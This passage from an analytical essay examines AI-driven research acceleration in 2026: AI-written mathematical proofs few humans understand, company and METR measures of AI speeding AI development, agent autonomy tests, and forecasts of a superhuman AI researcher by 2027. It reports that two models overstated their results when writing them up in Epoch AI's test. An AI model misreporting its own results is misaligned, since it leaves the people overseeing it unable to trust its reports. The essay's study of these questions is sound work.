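None of this gives a value for r, the returns to research. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make Claude better at proving theorems, so there is no feedback loop, as with logic solvers. The jump could also be a one-off, which Thorstad calls accelerated growth.

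The jump bears on the dispute between Thorstad and Yudkowsky. Thorstad argued that easy discoveries are scarce because of the problems themselves, not because of who works on them. Yet problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve turned out to be easy for a different kind of researcher. That supports Yudkowsky's view that the past pace of science is a poor guide to what more capable researchers could do.

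The depletion of good problems, which Thorstad compares to fishing out a pond, may matter more from now on. Tao thinks people are using up good open problems faster than new ones appear, and compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. At the rate in Binder's table, half of the problems still open in his top 100 would be solved in little more than a year. The number of new solutions would then fall even if AI kept improving, unless mathematicians or AI systems found good new questions at a similar pace.

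### Proofs that hardly anyone understands

People used to solve a problem and understand the solution more or less together, because somebody had to understand a proof to write it. AI can now write proofs before anyone understands them. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, under which, for many optimisation problems, even a good approximate answer is infeasible to compute. She found the AI paper that proved it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

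The Riemann proof is even further from being understood by people. Within two days, Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI tools. The guide explains how the hypothesis follows from one central inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress.

Whether this counts as a gain in knowledge depends on which account of progress one uses. By Bird's standard, knowledge has grown, because the hypothesis is true and the evidence for it is about as good as evidence gets. Kuhn and Laudan would count it as a solved problem. By Dellsén's standard, which is whether people can explain more than before, the gain so far is small. Before 2026 there was little need to choose between these accounts in mathematics, because they usually led to the same conclusion.

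Collas (2026) takes a position close to Dellsén's. He calls theorems and proofs the countable residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product. If he is right, the count of Binder's 32 solutions measures the wrong thing, as did every earlier count of solved problems. People trusted the earlier counts because proofs and understanding were produced together.

People can come to understand an AI's result quickly when they want to. After the model's result on Erdős's distance conjecture, mathematicians substantially improved it within weeks, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Understanding October's 372 results will take much more work, but OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI.

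The other reply is that a proof can be useful before any person understands it. In the October release, the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers in it cite the result about the zeta function. The AI system was already building on its own theorems without human readers, as in the exponential view, where each result makes further ones possible. But this makes people dependent on AI systems to use what those systems have found, which Aaronson thinks is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre.

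So far, the 372 results are a gain only in mathematics. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, which is normal for pure mathematics and doesn't count for much against them. He expects people who understood the new ideas would eventually put some to practical use.

### Whether laboratory science can follow

Mathematics is close to the best case for AI. A computer can confirm a proof, an attempt needs no equipment, and little is lost when an attempt fails, so a 6% success rate is excellent. If a company had to run a $20 million clinical trial to test each idea, the same success rate would mean spending about $340 million for each success and waiting years for every trial.

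Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, says that technology drives biology. Methods such as CRISPR gene editing and cryo-electron microscopy let people observe and change things they couldn't before, and whole fields appeared or died within years. An AI system could read everything biologists have published and still lack the measurement that would settle a question. Better reasoning might reduce the number of experiments biologists need, but we can't estimate by how much from a fiftyfold speed-up in solving mathematical problems.

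He also notes that biologists often keep data to themselves until a project is finished. Even if people drew up lists of open problems in biology, the lists would be harder to use, because outsiders would learn about discoveries late and couldn't check them with a program. A slow pace of published discoveries would therefore be weaker evidence of slow discovery in biology than in mathematics.

Results in AI research are harder to check than those in mathematics but easier to check than those in biology. A computer can score a new training method automatically, but only after running experiments that use a lot of expensive chips. The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests are small versions of that work, and they showed no clear acceleration in the months when AI began to solve famous mathematical problems. So unless AI companies have made faster progress in private, success in mathematics doesn't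 necessarily carry over even to a field where computers can score the results.

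## What AI companies' figures on faster research measure

In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. Some measure code written, while others measure tasks completed, researchers' time saved or progress in the models themselves. A large increase in code can accompany a much smaller increase in progress. By Anthropic's count, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, while outside evaluators estimate that its models are improving about twice as fast as before.

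### From code to progress

Moorhouse's point about bottlenecks applies to coding. If coding takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the same work takes 80% as long, so the researcher gets only 25% more done.

Computing power for experiments limits the gain further. The table keeps it fixed and uses Ho and Whitfill's weights of one third for labour and two thirds for computing power, so each figure in the last column is the cube root of the figure to its left.

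| Share of researchers' work that becomes instant | Work done per researcher | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.71 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 2.71 times |

The gains would be larger if labour mattered more. With equal weights, making half the work instant would speed up progress by 41% instead of 26%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If the company's staff used to spend half their time coding, instant coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects. To produce eight times as much code, they must be writing at least four times as much per project. Some of the extra code is probably worthwhile, such as tests that nobody had time to write before, but some may be padding. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote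 somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks when they could use AI.

More code doesn't reliably lead to more finished software, either. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software shipped. The French site Developpez.com, in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports that reviews took 49% longer, which cancelled out the time saved on writing code. AI researchers may lose less time to reviews, because they can discard an experiment's code once it has run.

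### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) comes closer to measuring research. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied a lot by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving inference code, which runs a trained model.

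An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company scored such tasks in September. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The omitted tasks were probably more open-ended, so the success rate for research as a whole may well be lower.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of inference coding tasks, and do nothing else. If the checks go from 10% of their tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved.

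Something like this may explain part of the rise. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, and found that monitoring of training runs had grown notably between January and August. But researchers may also give the agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold the success rate down. By July, success rates had generally risen at several levels of difficulty, so the agents probably did get better.

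Even a correct success rate doesn't measure the time saved. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo the whole task whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the agent saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. If checking takes an hour, the researcher loses an average of 19 minutes per task at 23% and saves 23 minutes at 46%. Doubling the success rate can therefore much more than double the time saved, provided that checking is quick.

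OpenAI also measures how much its agents work. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report the figure was $2,400. These figures measure research effort only roughly, because nobody knows how many agent-days are equivalent to one human day. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

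### Asking researchers how much time they save

Companies also survey their staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on such a survey, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far better and researchers have more practice with them, so AI probably saves them time now. But because people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up, their estimates aren't a reliable way to tell a 1.5-times speedup from a 3-times one.

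### Whether the models improve faster

The most direct evidence is the models' progress, and the companies report different things about it. Google DeepMind said in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

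People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% of changes made up 12% of the work, fully automating them would save at most 12% of researchers' time, so it isn't surprising that the index hardly changed.

On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term broadly, as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Under that definition, his remark fits the October report. If each new Gemini takes more research than the last, as each doubling of transistors did, AI's help may have kept progress steady.

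Kavukcuoglu also credits AI with the lab's faster launch schedule, but this is weaker evidence of faster progress, because a company can release the same improvement in one model or spread it over four.

At Anthropic, outsiders did the measuring. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index had risen since October 2025 with how quickly it rose before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

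| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

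In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that unreleased internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace, though someone could argue this from public models alone. He adds that the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points per year, which is twice as much progress only if a point now represents as much progress as it did in 2024. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks contain. A company that got much better at training models for such tasks could gain points faster without its models becoming better researchers at the same rate.

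METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the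 company's early-warning threshold. Because the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell a speedup just below two from a speedup of two, so two is a poor choice of threshold.

### Whether agents can do the research themselves

AI can speed up research a lot while people still make the important decisions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test of whether AI could do without those people. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, for instance, Sol's would have raised it to 53 and Fable's to 50.4.

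Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up, so any company that hands research over to AI still needs someone to check the claims.

The comparison is demanding because the human method worked, while other people presumably tried ideas that didn't. So 15% of its gain isn't the same as 15% of what an average researcher would achieve. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included the method. A test like this goes out of date as soon as models are trained on published work that contains the answer.

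Kirgis and co-authors avoided that problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by using two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A related essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that most benchmarks don't detect this weakness because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

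Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers to it harshly. Still, the result fits quite well with OpenAI's data, in which agents do much of the engineering and very little of the planning.

### How a faster company becomes an earlier date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In August 2026 the group reported that its forecasts had barely changed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them to much earlier dates, citing METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason.

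They forecast when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give AI a 35 to 65% chance of being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

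The first step is to work out AI's share of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7.

They then go back to their existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different assumptions, and keep only those in which AI has sped up progress by about that much in November 2026. In those futures AI is already good at research, so the superhuman researcher arrives early, with a median date of February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods:

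| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speed-up of research per index point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI has automated, extended | late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up, extended | mid-2028 |

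The straight-line method doesn't require AI to have caused the acceleration. If a level of ability was thirty months away at the old pace, it is about sixteen months away at 1.9 times that pace, whatever the reason. So doubts about METR's 80% guess weaken the update less than doubts about whether the faster pace will last.

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they aren't independent. Most rely on recent data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would shift several dates at once. The latest date relies on self-reports, which people tend to get wrong.

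Lifland and colleagues also trust METR's measurement over their own model. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%. Suppose someone started at 4% and thought METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading METR's assessment, they would put the chance that it is real at 25%. Someone who trusted the model less would go higher, and the model's failure is a reason to trust it less. But Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why it failed, and they published quickly and warn of possible errors, so the February 2027 date deserves less weight than the general shift towards earlier dates.

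A speed-up of 1.7 times is also hard to explain by AI labour alone. If labour has a weight of one third, Anthropic's researchers would have to get about five times as much done, as if four fifths of their work had become instant (the third row of the first table). That is hard to reconcile with agents failing at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, although those figures come from OpenAI, not Anthropic. Either labour matters more than Ho and Whitfill's weights suggest, or AI also makes better use of the computing power, or METR's guess is too high.

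A smaller speed-up would reverse much of the update to the forecast. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one and AI caused half of the increase, AI alone sped up research by a factor of only 1.2. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for May 2026, and their model gives later dates when they also require it to match that figure.

The update therefore depends on the slope of one company's capability index over about a year. If Anthropic's next few models improve at the old rate, the past year will look like a jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Six months at the old rate would bring the average since October 2025 down from 1.9 to 1.6. The redacted evidence could also show that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean progress sped up less than it seemed. Or the index could keep rising quickly while new models still fail on unpublished research questions like those Kirgis and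 co-authors used. In that case METR would be right about the pace, but the forecast would still be wrong, because the index would not have measured the ability that a superhuman researcher needs.
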